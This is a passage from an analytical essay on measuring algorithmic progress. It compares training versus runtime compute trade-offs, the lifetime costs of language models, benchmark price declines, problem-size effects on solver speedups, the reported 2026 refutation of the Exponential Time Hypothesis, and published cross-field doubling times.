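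At a rate of r, a compute-equivalent gain of G would convert into a runtime gain of G^r. For the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, this gives about 150 with Ord's rate of 0.5, about 130,000 with Jones's 1.18, and about 9 million with the rate of 1.6 for weak Hex agents. None of these conversions is valid, because the rates come from other tasks and a factor of 22,000 is far outside the range over which most of these trades work.

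The rate can differ between tasks even for the same two models. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a ninth of the compute. The larger model gained about five times as many points per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench.

On some tasks, extra runtime compute can't replace training compute. If a model's chance of success on a question is zero, pass@k stays at zero for every k. Villalobos and Atkinson expect the trade to fail for questions that require specific factual knowledge, since extra runtime compute can't supply facts the model never learned. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) tested models on tasks that included planning and NP-hard problems, a class that includes SAT and mixed-integer programming. The benefit of extra runtime compute shrank as the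 problems became more complex, and using more tokens did not always raise accuracy. Sampling may find values that satisfy a formula, which are easy to check, but it can't prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, as a solver can, no matter how many attempts fail.

A conventional linear programming solver uses no training compute, so it has none to trade for runtime compute. Its developers write the simplex or barrier method by hand, and the program learns nothing from data before it receives an instance. The programs behind Koch and colleagues' ninefold speedup therefore have no versions that reach the same performance with more training and shorter running times.

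The time spent on automatic tuning is the closest thing a solver has to a training budget. A researcher could tune a solver for an hour, a day and a month, time it on new instances after each, and calculate an exchange rate between tuning time and solving time for that solver and type of instance. The researcher still couldn't use this rate to convert the ninefold speedup into a training gain, because Koch and colleagues ran every solver with its default settings.

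## Adding one-time and per-use costs together

Two systems with equal performance can differ in both training and running costs. One way to compare them is to add up everything each will use over its lifetime. Suppose training takes T operations (T no longer means running time here), each use takes c operations, and people use the system Q times. Then

lifetime cost = T + Qc

total gain = (T(old) + Q × c(old)) / (T(new) + Q × c(new))

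When Q is small, the training costs dominate, and the total gain is close to T(old)/T(new), the compute-equivalent gain. When Q is very large, the total gain is close to c(old)/c(new), the runtime speedup counted in operations. Between these limits, it is a weighted average of the two ratios:

total gain = w × T(old)/T(new) + (1 − w) × c(old)/c(new)

The weight w is training's share of the new system's lifetime compute, so the total gain lies between the training ratio and the runtime ratio.

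A conventional solver has a T close to zero, so its runtime speedup is its total gain, however many instances someone solves. Training Stockfish's neural network takes compute, but the amount is negligible next to the compute used in all the games people play with the engine.

### Two models that tie at ten billion queries

Suppose model A takes 10²⁵ operations to train and 10¹⁴ per query. Model B performs equally well but takes 10²⁴ operations to train and 10¹⁵ per query. Replacing A with B gives these total gains:

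| Queries | Lifetime cost of A | Lifetime cost of B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 1.001 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9.1 |
| 10⁹ | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | 0.20 |
| 10¹² | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.001 × 10²⁷ | 0.11 |

B is about ten times better for few queries, when training accounts for most of the compute, and ten times worse for very many, when runtime does. Measuring only one of the two would make B look like either a tenfold advance or a tenfold setback.

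Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give a general formula for the volume at which two such models tie. In the notation used here, it is

Q* = (T(A) − T(B)) / (c(B) − c(A)) = (9 × 10²⁴) / (9 × 10¹⁴) = 10¹⁰

There is no break-even volume if one system needs less compute than the other both to train and to run. For example, EfficientNet-b0 needs 44 times less training compute than AlexNet and about half as many operations per image. Its total gain is therefore between about 2 and 44, depending on the number of images, Q.

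Developers rarely know Q in advance. Zhao and Ren show that expected cost depends only on average demand if the cost per use is fixed, whereas the chance of having chosen the cheaper model depends on the whole distribution of demand. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 10⁹ queries and a 10% chance of 10¹². Average demand is then about 10¹¹ queries, and A's expected lifetime cost is about a fifth of B's, but B still has a 90% chance of being cheaper.

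### Training past the compute-optimal point

Many developers deliberately overtrain a smaller model, like A, so that each query takes less compute. Meta trained the smaller version of Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 1,875 tokens per parameter, whereas the usual rule of thumb is 20.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how far a developer should go. They looked for the number of parameters N and training tokens D that reach a given loss with the fewest operations in total:

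lifetime cost = 6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use)

In their main example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens with it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer reaches the same loss and saves 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17% of the total for training and use. By the formula, the smaller model uses 2.4 × 10²² fewer operations to process the 2 trillion tokens, so its extra training must take about 0.7 × 10²². The two models therefore require the same total number of operations at roughly 600 billion processed tokens.

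With higher demand, the best model is smaller still. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens of use, Sardana and colleagues recommend training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text. Training compute rises by about 29% and runtime compute falls by 55%, which reduces the total by 28%. The compute-equivalent gain in training alone is 0.78, which is a loss, but the runtime speedup is 2.2 and the total gain is about 1.4.

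These savings rely on a scaling law that other researchers fitted mostly to models with fewer than 100 training tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that loss kept falling even at 10,000 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio they tried. However, it fell more slowly than a law fitted to ordinary ratios would predict, so the scaling law probably overestimates the benefit of extreme overtraining.

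A developer also has to choose the model's size before anyone uses it, which means forecasting demand. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) mentions this as a limitation of the method, and instead adds the model's architecture to the scaling law to find designs that run efficiently. Roberts and colleagues, who recommend overtraining for models that make many attempts at each question, found that the best amount of training was somewhat lower if the developer planned to fine-tune the model, but still far above the Chinchilla rule.

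If a developer can forecast Q and trade training for runtime compute freely, there is a simple rule for the cheapest split. At an exchange rate of r, adding 1% to training compute cuts runtime compute by r%. This is worth doing until the extra training costs as much as it saves, which happens when

T = r × Qc

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, the rate is about 1, so a developer should use about as much compute for training as for running the model. For example, a developer who uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running the model could switch to 10 of each, cutting the total from 101 to 20. Epoch AI found a similar balance at OpenAI, based on Sam Altman's statement that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Training on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as generating 30 trillion.

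With an equal split, w is one half, and the total gain is the plain average of the training and runtime ratios. If training compute falls tenfold and runtime compute doesn't change, the total gain is 5.5. The rule fails once a developer has run out of known ways to trade one kind of compute for the other, or if the developer misjudges demand.

### The falling price of a fixed score

A solver speedup measures how much less computing time a finished program needs to get the same result. The closest counterpart for language models is the falling cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Price of Progress*, using token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from Internet Archive copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. For each model, they multiplied the lowest price any provider offered by the number of tokens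 the model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark tests. A reasoning model with cheap tokens but very long answers therefore counts as expensive.

They then fitted

log(benchmark price) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × time

where logit(score) is log(score/(1 − score)) and b₂ shows how fast the price changes at an equal score. The main estimates use only "frontier" models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The table shows the factor by which prices fell per year, with 90% confidence intervals:

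| Models | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, all | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) |
| Frontier, open-weight | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | Too few models |
| Frontier, open-weight, corrected for hardware | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) | Too few models |
| All open-weight, corrected for hardware | 0.85 (0.4–1.7) | 1.9 (1.0–3.6) | Too few models |

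The first row shows the fall in price that customers saw. Some of that fall came from competition, because the only company offering a model can charge more than it costs to run, and may reduce its margin later. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so Gundlach and colleagues expect its price to stay close to the cost of running it. They also divided by 1.43 to allow for cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of about 3 a year is their estimate of algorithmic progress.

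This estimate measures c alone, as a solver speedup does, because a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model did not pay to train it. The estimate includes gains from any technical improvement besides hardware, including better training data and distillation.

The factor of 3 is less certain than the agreement between two benchmarks suggests. It comes from data restricted to the frontier, and across all open-weight models, prices at an equal GPQA score did not fall after accounting for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for something other than a low price per benchmark point, such as speed. The frontier estimate suits a buyer who always picks the best value, much as Koch and colleagues' virtual best solver suits a user who owns every program.

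The hardware correction may also be slightly too large. It assumes that costs fall by 30% a year, which means dividing by 1/0.7, or 1.43. But according to its title, the Epoch AI estimate behind the correction is that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 instead would leave a factor of about 3.6 a year. Gundlach and colleagues support their result with a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency on fixed hardware, but that gain built up between 2023 and 2025, so it is only about 1.8-fold a year.

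Other choices change the rate far more. Prices fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA scores and 1.7-fold a year among those with the lowest. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a post on LessWrong, fits three kinds of trend line to one coding benchmark and gets halving times of 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months. These are equivalent to yearly falls ranging from 31-fold to over 3,000-fold.

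### Whether runtime costs are a lasting burden

Although a fixed score becomes cheaper to reach, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. On GPQA, holding the price constant cut the measured yearly improvement of frontier models by about half.

Ord regards this as a lasting change in the economics of AI. Much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from longer answers, which raise c. If Q doubles, the training cost per use, T/Q, falls by half, but c stays the same, so a company can't make up for higher running costs by adding customers. In comments on *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord added that many people pay about $1 a day and that most wouldn't pay much more than $10. After one tenfold increase, runtime compute per query could therefore grow only as fast as efficiency improves,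 which Ord put at about threefold a year. A commenter replied that models with more runtime compute will do longer and more valuable tasks, and that people will pay more for them.

Epoch AI agrees that the first system to do a hard task may be expensive on every use, but expects the cost to fall quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Although its tokens cost more, the total cost was about a third as much, roughly a fivefold fall per year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold per year. At the higher rate, a task that costs $50,000 at first would cost $500 two years later. The trend could slow if models below a certain size can't do such work at all. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of small distilled models, which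 tend to be more brittle in other uses.

Ord had already allowed for falling costs, so part of the disagreement is about how fast they fall. Suppose a system can do a job but costs 100 times what users will pay. It would become affordable in a little over four years if costs fell threefold a year, in about three years at fivefold, and in two at tenfold. For the prices customers pay, the first row of the table supports Epoch AI's range better than Ord's threefold. Ord's argument is stronger for customers who always want the newest capability, since each new record starts from a higher cost.

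In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord tried to measure that starting cost. The evaluation organization METR had plotted the length of task each AI agent could complete with a 50% success rate against the cost of running the agent. Task length was the time a person would need. Ord divided the cost by this length to get an hourly rate. At their most efficient, agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a human engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

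Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that longer tasks take more work no matter who does them, so rising costs show that progress depends on heavier spending only if they rise relative to a human's cost. Ord's hourly rates adjust for task length, but they come from a few models on one chart, and Ord suspects that the estimated costs for OpenAI's models are several times too high. The rates are at best moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the most capable agents is rising.

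### Choosing Q and deciding who pays

For a developer, Q is usually the number of uses before a newer model replaces the current one, and it can be very large. By Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to process one token is about the square root of the number used in training. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations would then need about 3 × 10¹² per token, and the compute used to run it would exceed its training compute after about 3 trillion tokens. At 100 billion tokens a day, that takes about a month.

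The comparison has to use the same Q for both systems, even though a cheaper system usually attracts more use. According to IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper, your bill keeps going up*, Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per person per month. A larger bill doesn't show that the technology became less efficient, because the engineers were also doing more with it.

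The developer pays T, while its customers pay a price that may cover c, some share of T and a profit. People who download an open-weight model pay only to run it. Their total gain is the runtime ratio, however few queries they make, so they would prefer model A to model B even for a single query. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that open-weight models become less attractive when performance depends more on runtime compute, because nobody has paid for that compute in advance.

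The result also depends on whether one adds up operations or money. Most runtime compute is used later than training compute, when hardware is cheaper, but an operation may cost more during use than during training if the chips spend more time waiting for data. Zhao and Ren therefore recommend using measured costs rather than operation counts for actual decisions.

### Failed runs and experiments

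Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* follows the usual practice of counting only the final training run. It adds that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if one includes experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Including experiments can also reverse the comparison between models A and B. If B's developers used ten times the compute of its final run on failed runs and experiments, B's T rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵. If A needed no failed runs or experiments, A takes less compute both to train and to run, so B has no advantage at any volume. If A's developers also used ten times the compute of its final run, B keeps its tenfold training advantage, but the break-even volume rises from 10 billion queries to 110 billion.

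Whether T should include the experiments depends on what it is meant to measure. Someone who repeats a known recipe uses compute only on the final run and perhaps a few mistakes, so the experiments don't belong in T. They do belong if T measures the compute it took to produce the model for the first time. Laboratories also reuse what they learn in later models, and there is no obvious way to divide an experiment's compute among those models.

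Any rule for what counts toward T has to apply to solvers too. A hand-written solver has a T near zero only because nobody counts the test runs its developers used to choose between versions.

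## How problem size changes the size of a gain

Adding up lifetime costs requires a running cost per use, c. For a solver, c depends on instance size, often very steeply, and the value of a faster program also depends on size.

### What a fixed speedup buys

Suppose a new solver is 50 times faster on every instance. Someone who goes on solving the same instances saves 98% of the running time. Someone who would rather solve larger instances in the old time gets an increase that depends on how running time grows with the size n. If it grows as n³, the new size n′ satisfies

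n′³ = 50 × n³, so n′ = 50^(1/3) × n ≈ 3.7n

If it grows as 1.1ⁿ, then

1.1^n′ = 50 × 1.1ⁿ, so n′ = n + log 50 / log 1.1 ≈ n + 41

A user who could handle problems of size 1,000 can now handle a size of about 3,700 if runtime grows cubically with problem size, or 1,041 if it grows exponentially.

Looking ahead in chess is exponential in this sense. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a game with ten possible moves at each turn. A program evaluates 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. In that game, a 50-fold speedup lets the program look 1.7 moves further ahead, however far it already looks.

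### Speedups that grow with the instance

Now suppose that a new algorithm lowers the base from 1.10 to 1.05, so that running time grows as 1.05ⁿ. The speedup is then

(1.10 / 1.05)ⁿ ≈ 1.048ⁿ

If an old algorithm takes time proportional to 1.10^n and a new one takes time proportional to 1.05^n, the speedup is about 10 at n = 50, 50 at n = 84 and 11,000 at n = 200. All three numbers describe the same advance, so a single reported speedup mostly reflects the size of the test instances. The gain in size is easier to summarize. In the time the old algorithm needs for an instance of size n, the new one can solve one of size n × log 1.10 / log 1.05, or about 1.95n.

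The speedup also depends on whether the problem size is chosen to suit the old algorithm or the new one. At n = 50, which the old algorithm can solve, the new one is about 10 times faster. In the time the old algorithm takes at n = 50, the new one can solve a problem with n = 98, where it is about 95 times faster. Christiano proposed two chess matches at different levels for the same reason.

3-SAT, in which each clause has at most three entries, is a real example of a falling base. Trying every setting of the n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm from 1985 whose running time grows as 1.618ⁿ. By August 2026 the best proved bound was about 1.307ⁿ, according to the problem page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. If all other factors cancel, the newer bound is lower by a factor of about 70 for 20 variables and about 1.9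 billion for 100. These factors compare guarantees for the hardest formula of each size and are not measured speedups. The newer algorithm also relies on random choices.

An algorithm with a lower base may carry a large fixed overhead. If the one with base 1.05 needs K times as many steps to begin with, it overtakes the old one at

n = log K / log(1.10 / 1.05)

The new algorithm becomes faster at a problem size of about 150 when the overhead K is 1,000, and about 450 when K is 1 billion. A millionfold increase in overhead only triples that size.

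### The same calculation for training budgets

For a model in training, the budget C plays the part of the size. Let a × C^(−α) be the old method's loss above the unavoidable minimum and b × C^(−β) the new method's. If the new method matches the old one with budget C′, then

a × C^(−α) = b × C′^(−β)

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

and the compute-equivalent gain is

f(C) = C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

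The gain is the same at every budget only if α = β, which makes the exponent on C zero. This constant gain can still be large. If α and β are both 0.093, a method that removes 10% of the avoidable loss at every budget has a gain of (1/0.9)^(1/0.093), or about 3.1.

If β is larger than α, the gain grows with the budget. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to the LSTM and the Transformer have a = 39.7, α = 0.067, b = 86.2 and β = 0.093, which gives

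f(C) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. A tenfold increase in the Transformer's own budget multiplies it by about 2.4, because the LSTM's budget must grow more than tenfold to match.

If the two curves are extended to smaller amounts of compute, they cross at about 10¹³ operations, and below that the LSTM would be the better choice. The crossing is far outside the data, since the fits begin at 10¹⁶ operations, but it illustrates a risk that Gundlach and colleagues mention. A method could do worse than an alternative in small experiments and better in large ones, and a laboratory that tests ideas only on small models would discard it.

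Small differences in the exponents also matter over a wide enough range. Gundlach and colleagues fit an exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the older one. This implies that the gain from the improvements made after 2017 grows by about 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, which would come to a factor of 1.6 over five tenfold increases. However, they treat this gain as the same at any budget.

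A gain can even shrink and then grow as the compute budget increases. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data gives a gain of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ operations, almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹, and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²². The Kaplan rule gives about the right balance near 10¹⁹ operations but wastes compute at smaller and larger budgets, so a comparison made only near 10¹⁹ would show almost no benefit.

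### Who chooses the size

In both fields, a gain is the ratio between two curves of compute or runtime, one for each method being compared. When solver speedups are larger on large optimization models, as in Bixby's tests, the average speedup over a test library depends on the mix of model sizes in it. An average over training runs would likewise depend on the mix of compute budgets.

Developers have more control over training compute than solver users have over problem size. An airline with 200 crews to schedule does not benefit from the 11,000-fold speedup an algorithm would give on a larger instance. The airline can plan for a week instead of a day or include more detail, but only within limits set by the problem. A developer can choose the training budget, so if the gain grows with compute, the developer can obtain a larger gain by using more compute, without anyone improving the algorithm.

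This makes the reference scale harder to interpret for training. Anyone with an instance of size n = 200 and a copy of the solver can get the speedup at that size, but only those who can pay for the largest training runs can get the Transformer's gain over the LSTM at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have benefited developers with large budgets more than those with small ones.

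### A survey of 113 families of algorithms

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) is the most extensive attempt to compare gains at different problem sizes. Sherry and Thompson wanted to know whether the linear programming example in the report to the White House was typical. They assembled 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. Each family consists of all the exact methods for one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a network. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if it lowered the growth rate of its family's worst-case running time, for example from n² to n log n.

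For nearest-neighbor search, which finds the stored point closest to a new one, the newest algorithm is by calculation about 15 times faster than the first with 100 points and about 4 million times faster with 100 million points. These speedups fit a change from n steps to log n steps, because 100 / log₂ 100 is about 15.

For 110 of the families, Sherry and Thompson converted the total gain into an average yearly rate and compared it with the improvement in processors on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017:

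| Problem size n | Median gain per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

*Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, reports a 50,000-fold improvement in hardware since 1978. If that figure covers the same 39 years, processors improved by about 32% a year, slightly faster than the median algorithm family at a problem size of one billion. The median family improved faster than hardware only at problem sizes above about 1.06 trillion.

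Improvement rates varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems, because some had already reached the mathematical optimum and others remain intractable at these sizes. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because someone replaced an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one. For example, building an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking up stored items quickly, took exponential time by the obvious method. In 1971, Donald Knuth reduced this to n², and Hu and Tucker reduced it to n log n. No exact method has had a better growth rate since, so a yearly average for this family spreads the improvements of a single year over decades.

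The yearly rates also depend on the first algorithm in each family, which was often a brute-force method that makes later ones look good. But the survey counts only improvements to the worst-case growth rate. Koch and colleagues' ninefold speedup for linear programming would count as zero if it came only from better versions of existing methods. The same applies to clause learning, which transformed SAT solving in practice, although other algorithms have the best proved bounds.

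Sherry and Thompson left constant factors out of their main calculation, so an algorithm that takes 4n steps counts the same as one that takes n. To check whether this mattered, they reconstructed the number of steps, including constants, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. The gains were nearly identical with and without the constants. They warn that the families they could not check may be different, because complicated algorithms tend to have larger constants and their steps are harder to count. For example, the fast matrix multiplication methods descended from the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm have such large constants that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever implemented one.

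### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, SAT became a far more extreme example of a better growth rate that nobody can use. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that, under this hypothesis, there is some constant c > 0 for which every 3-SAT algorithm needs 2^(cn) steps. Researchers could then keep lowering the base, but never get it arbitrarily close to 1.

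AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved the hypothesis false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time is

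2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant K, and the algorithms count the satisfying settings as well as deciding whether there are any.

The fraction log log n / √(log n) goes to zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it does so extraordinarily slowly. With K set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is as follows:

| Variables | Exponent in the new bound | Exponent in the old record, 1.307ⁿ |
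|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1.00n | 0.39n |
| 2⁶⁴ | 0.75n | 0.39n |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 0.50n | 0.39n |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 0.31n | 0.39n |

Even with this generous constant, the new bound beats the old record only above about 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. Sherry and Thompson's criteria would count the new algorithm as an improvement because its growth rate is lower. But by their calculation, which ignores constants, it would be slower than its predecessor at a thousand, a million and a billion variables.

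The true constants are much worse. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that Anthropic's algorithm, as published, overtakes the best earlier ones at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables. Proved and conjectured refinements lower this to about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). For the easier case of formulas with as many clauses as variables, the refined crossover is at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the better of OpenAI's two versions tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses. It is therefore exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

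When the new algorithm had a lower base, a large overhead hardly delayed the point at which it won. Here constants matter much more because the exponent falls so slowly. For formulas measured by their number of clauses m, Anthropic's bound has the simpler form 2^(K × m / √(log m)). The exponent falls to m/10 only when √(log m) reaches 10K, which takes 2¹⁰⁰ clauses if K is 1, 2⁴⁰⁰ if K is 2, and 2¹⁶⁰⁰ if K is 4. Majdoddin argues that better constants alone cannot solve this and proves that, under a simplified cost model, no algorithm built in the same general way can win on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a usable method would need a different kind of construction.

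Developers of practical SAT solvers therefore have nothing to adopt from either algorithm. The solvers that Fichte and Biere tested still take as long on the same formulas as they did before October.

The old record bound allows about 10¹¹⁶ steps for a formula with 1,000 variables, yet solvers routinely decide much larger formulas. According to MIT CSAIL lecture notes, solvers are often very efficient in practice, although some real instances still take them exponential time. A worst-case bound has to cover the hardest formula of each size, but formulas from hardware design or planning have structure that clause learning can exploit. Proved bounds and solver speed can therefore improve independently.

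The refutation also changed less in theory than one might expect. Fortnow points out that it doesn't give faster algorithms for Subset Sum or the Traveling Salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take about 2^(n/2) and 2ⁿ steps. These problems can be translated into 3-SAT, but the running time then depends on the number of variables in the formula, which is far too large. If a problem with n cities became a formula with n² variables, for example, even a running time of 2^(0.01n²) would be worse than 2ⁿ once n exceeded 100.

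Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that hundreds of other problems have no fast algorithms. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these results hold almost unchanged under a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Under this assumption, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0, which rules out even 2^(n^0.99) steps. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n.

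### Larger tasks and more compute per task

For AI agents, task length is the counterpart of instance size. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on rising costs, uses the term "inference scaling" only when a model's compute rises relative to the cost of having a person do the same task, not when it rises because the task is larger.

Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and last year's agent did one-hour tasks for $10. If this year's agent does ten-hour tasks for $100, the cost per task has risen tenfold but is still a tenth of the person's, so cost would not prevent another such step. If this year's agent instead spends $100 on a two-hour task, its cost has risen from 10% to 50% of the person's, and if that percentage doubled, the agent would cost as much as the person. The cost per task is $100 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Similarly, longer running times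 do not show that a solver got worse if its users moved on to larger instances.

Greenblatt suspects that models in 2025 mostly took on larger tasks for a similar fraction of what a person would cost, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a judgment, since the curves in the post use invented data. In those curves, an agent's cost first rises in proportion to task length, as a person's does, and then rises faster.

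An efficiency gain lets an agent do longer tasks, but how much longer depends on how quickly cost grows with task length, as with solvers. Where cost is proportional to length, an agent that becomes 50 times cheaper to run can do tasks 50 times as long for the same money. For tasks whose answers are easy to check, Greenblatt expects a wide range of lengths in which doubling the length might take about eight times the compute. With that cubic growth, the same gain would allow tasks only 3.7 times as long.

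Ord replied that METR's published curves start out looking even better than proportional, with task length in some cases growing as the fifth power of compute. Greenblatt answered that METR had obtained the low-cost end of these curves by cutting agents off early. An agent told in advance that its budget was small might do much better there, which would make the true curve less steep. Ord accepted this. He had also noticed that the curves for OpenAI's models cross one another, except for that of o1-preview, which was worse throughout. A newer model may therefore be cheaper than an older one at one task length and more expensive at another.

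## Testing the published cross-field comparisons

Although a gain can change with problem size, comparisons between fields usually give each field a single number. Erdil and colleagues collected four such numbers in a table showing how long software efficiency took to double. The last column below lists what the underlying studies measured:

| Field | Doubling time | Period | Measured quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
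| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | Training compute |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | Training samples |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | Number of formulas decided |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | Running time |

The computer vision figure is an average from a statistical model. In the same study, the rate depended heavily on the target accuracy.

The reinforcement learning figure, from a 2021 study by Florian Dorner, counts samples, the steps of experience an agent collects by acting in an environment such as a video game. Needing fewer samples doesn't necessarily save compute. A method that needs half as many samples but does four times as much computation on each would double both sample efficiency and training compute. It could still help someone training a robot, which collects experience slowly.

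The two-year doubling time for SAT was inferred rather than measured. Erdil and colleagues combined Moore's law with a statement by Fichte and colleagues, in the abstract of the time leap paper, that algorithms had at least as much impact as hardware. Moore's law is the rule of thumb that computer hardware doubles in efficiency every two years, which would be a factor of about 1,000 over 20 years. Koch and colleagues measured a hardware factor of only about 20 between processors roughly that far apart in age.

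If hardware and solvers each contributed a factor of 20 to the near-tie in the time leap, solver speed would have doubled every 3.0 to 3.7 years, since the solvers were 13 to 16 years apart. This estimate also assumes that an improvement speeds up every formula equally, which the time leap results contradict.

The linear programming figure comes from a direct measurement. A ninefold speedup in 20 years means one doubling every 6.3 years (20/log₂ 9). The dates in the table are slightly off, since Koch and colleagues compared programs from 2000–2003 with programs from about 2020, but an 18-year span would only shorten the doubling time to 5.7 years. The table has no entry for mixed-integer programming, but the same formula gives a doubling time of about 3.5 years (20/log₂ 50) for the 50-fold speedup on instances that both generations of programs could solve.

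### How the ranking changes

Doubling times are easier to compare than total gains such as 22,000 or 9, which also depend on how many years a study covers. But a doubling time still depends on which cost, instances and scale the researchers chose. Other results for solvers and machine learning give very different values:

| Measurement | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer, one-hour limit, failures counted as the limit | 37 in 20 years | 3.8 years |
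| Mixed-integer, 24-hour limit, failures counted as 100 times the limit | 8,125 in 20 years | 1.5 years |
| Mixed-integer, Bixby's chain of versions | 1.1 million in 24 years | 14 months |
| Linear programming, Grötschel's single model | 43,000 in 15 years | 12 months |
| Image recognition at AlexNet's accuracy | 44 in 7 years | 16 months |
| Language-model training, small models | 20 in 11 years | 2.5 years |
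| Language-model training, largest budgets | 3,360 in 11 years | 11 months |

The same mixed-integer programming solvers improved more slowly than the two-year figure for SAT under one rule for handling failures and faster under another. Language-model training improved as fast as reinforcement learning at the largest budgets, but more slowly than SAT for small models. At an even smaller reference scale, some advances might not count as progress. In the experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), techniques meant for large amounts of compute made small models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew.

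It is fairly certain that running time for ordinary linear programs since about 2000 has fallen much more slowly than the training compute needed for image recognition. The running time took 6.3 years to halve, while the training compute took 16 months or less. But this doesn't show that vision researchers were more productive, because many more people may have been working on image recognition.

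### Estimating the return to research

Erdil and colleagues compiled their table to estimate how much progress a field gets from additional research. They used an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

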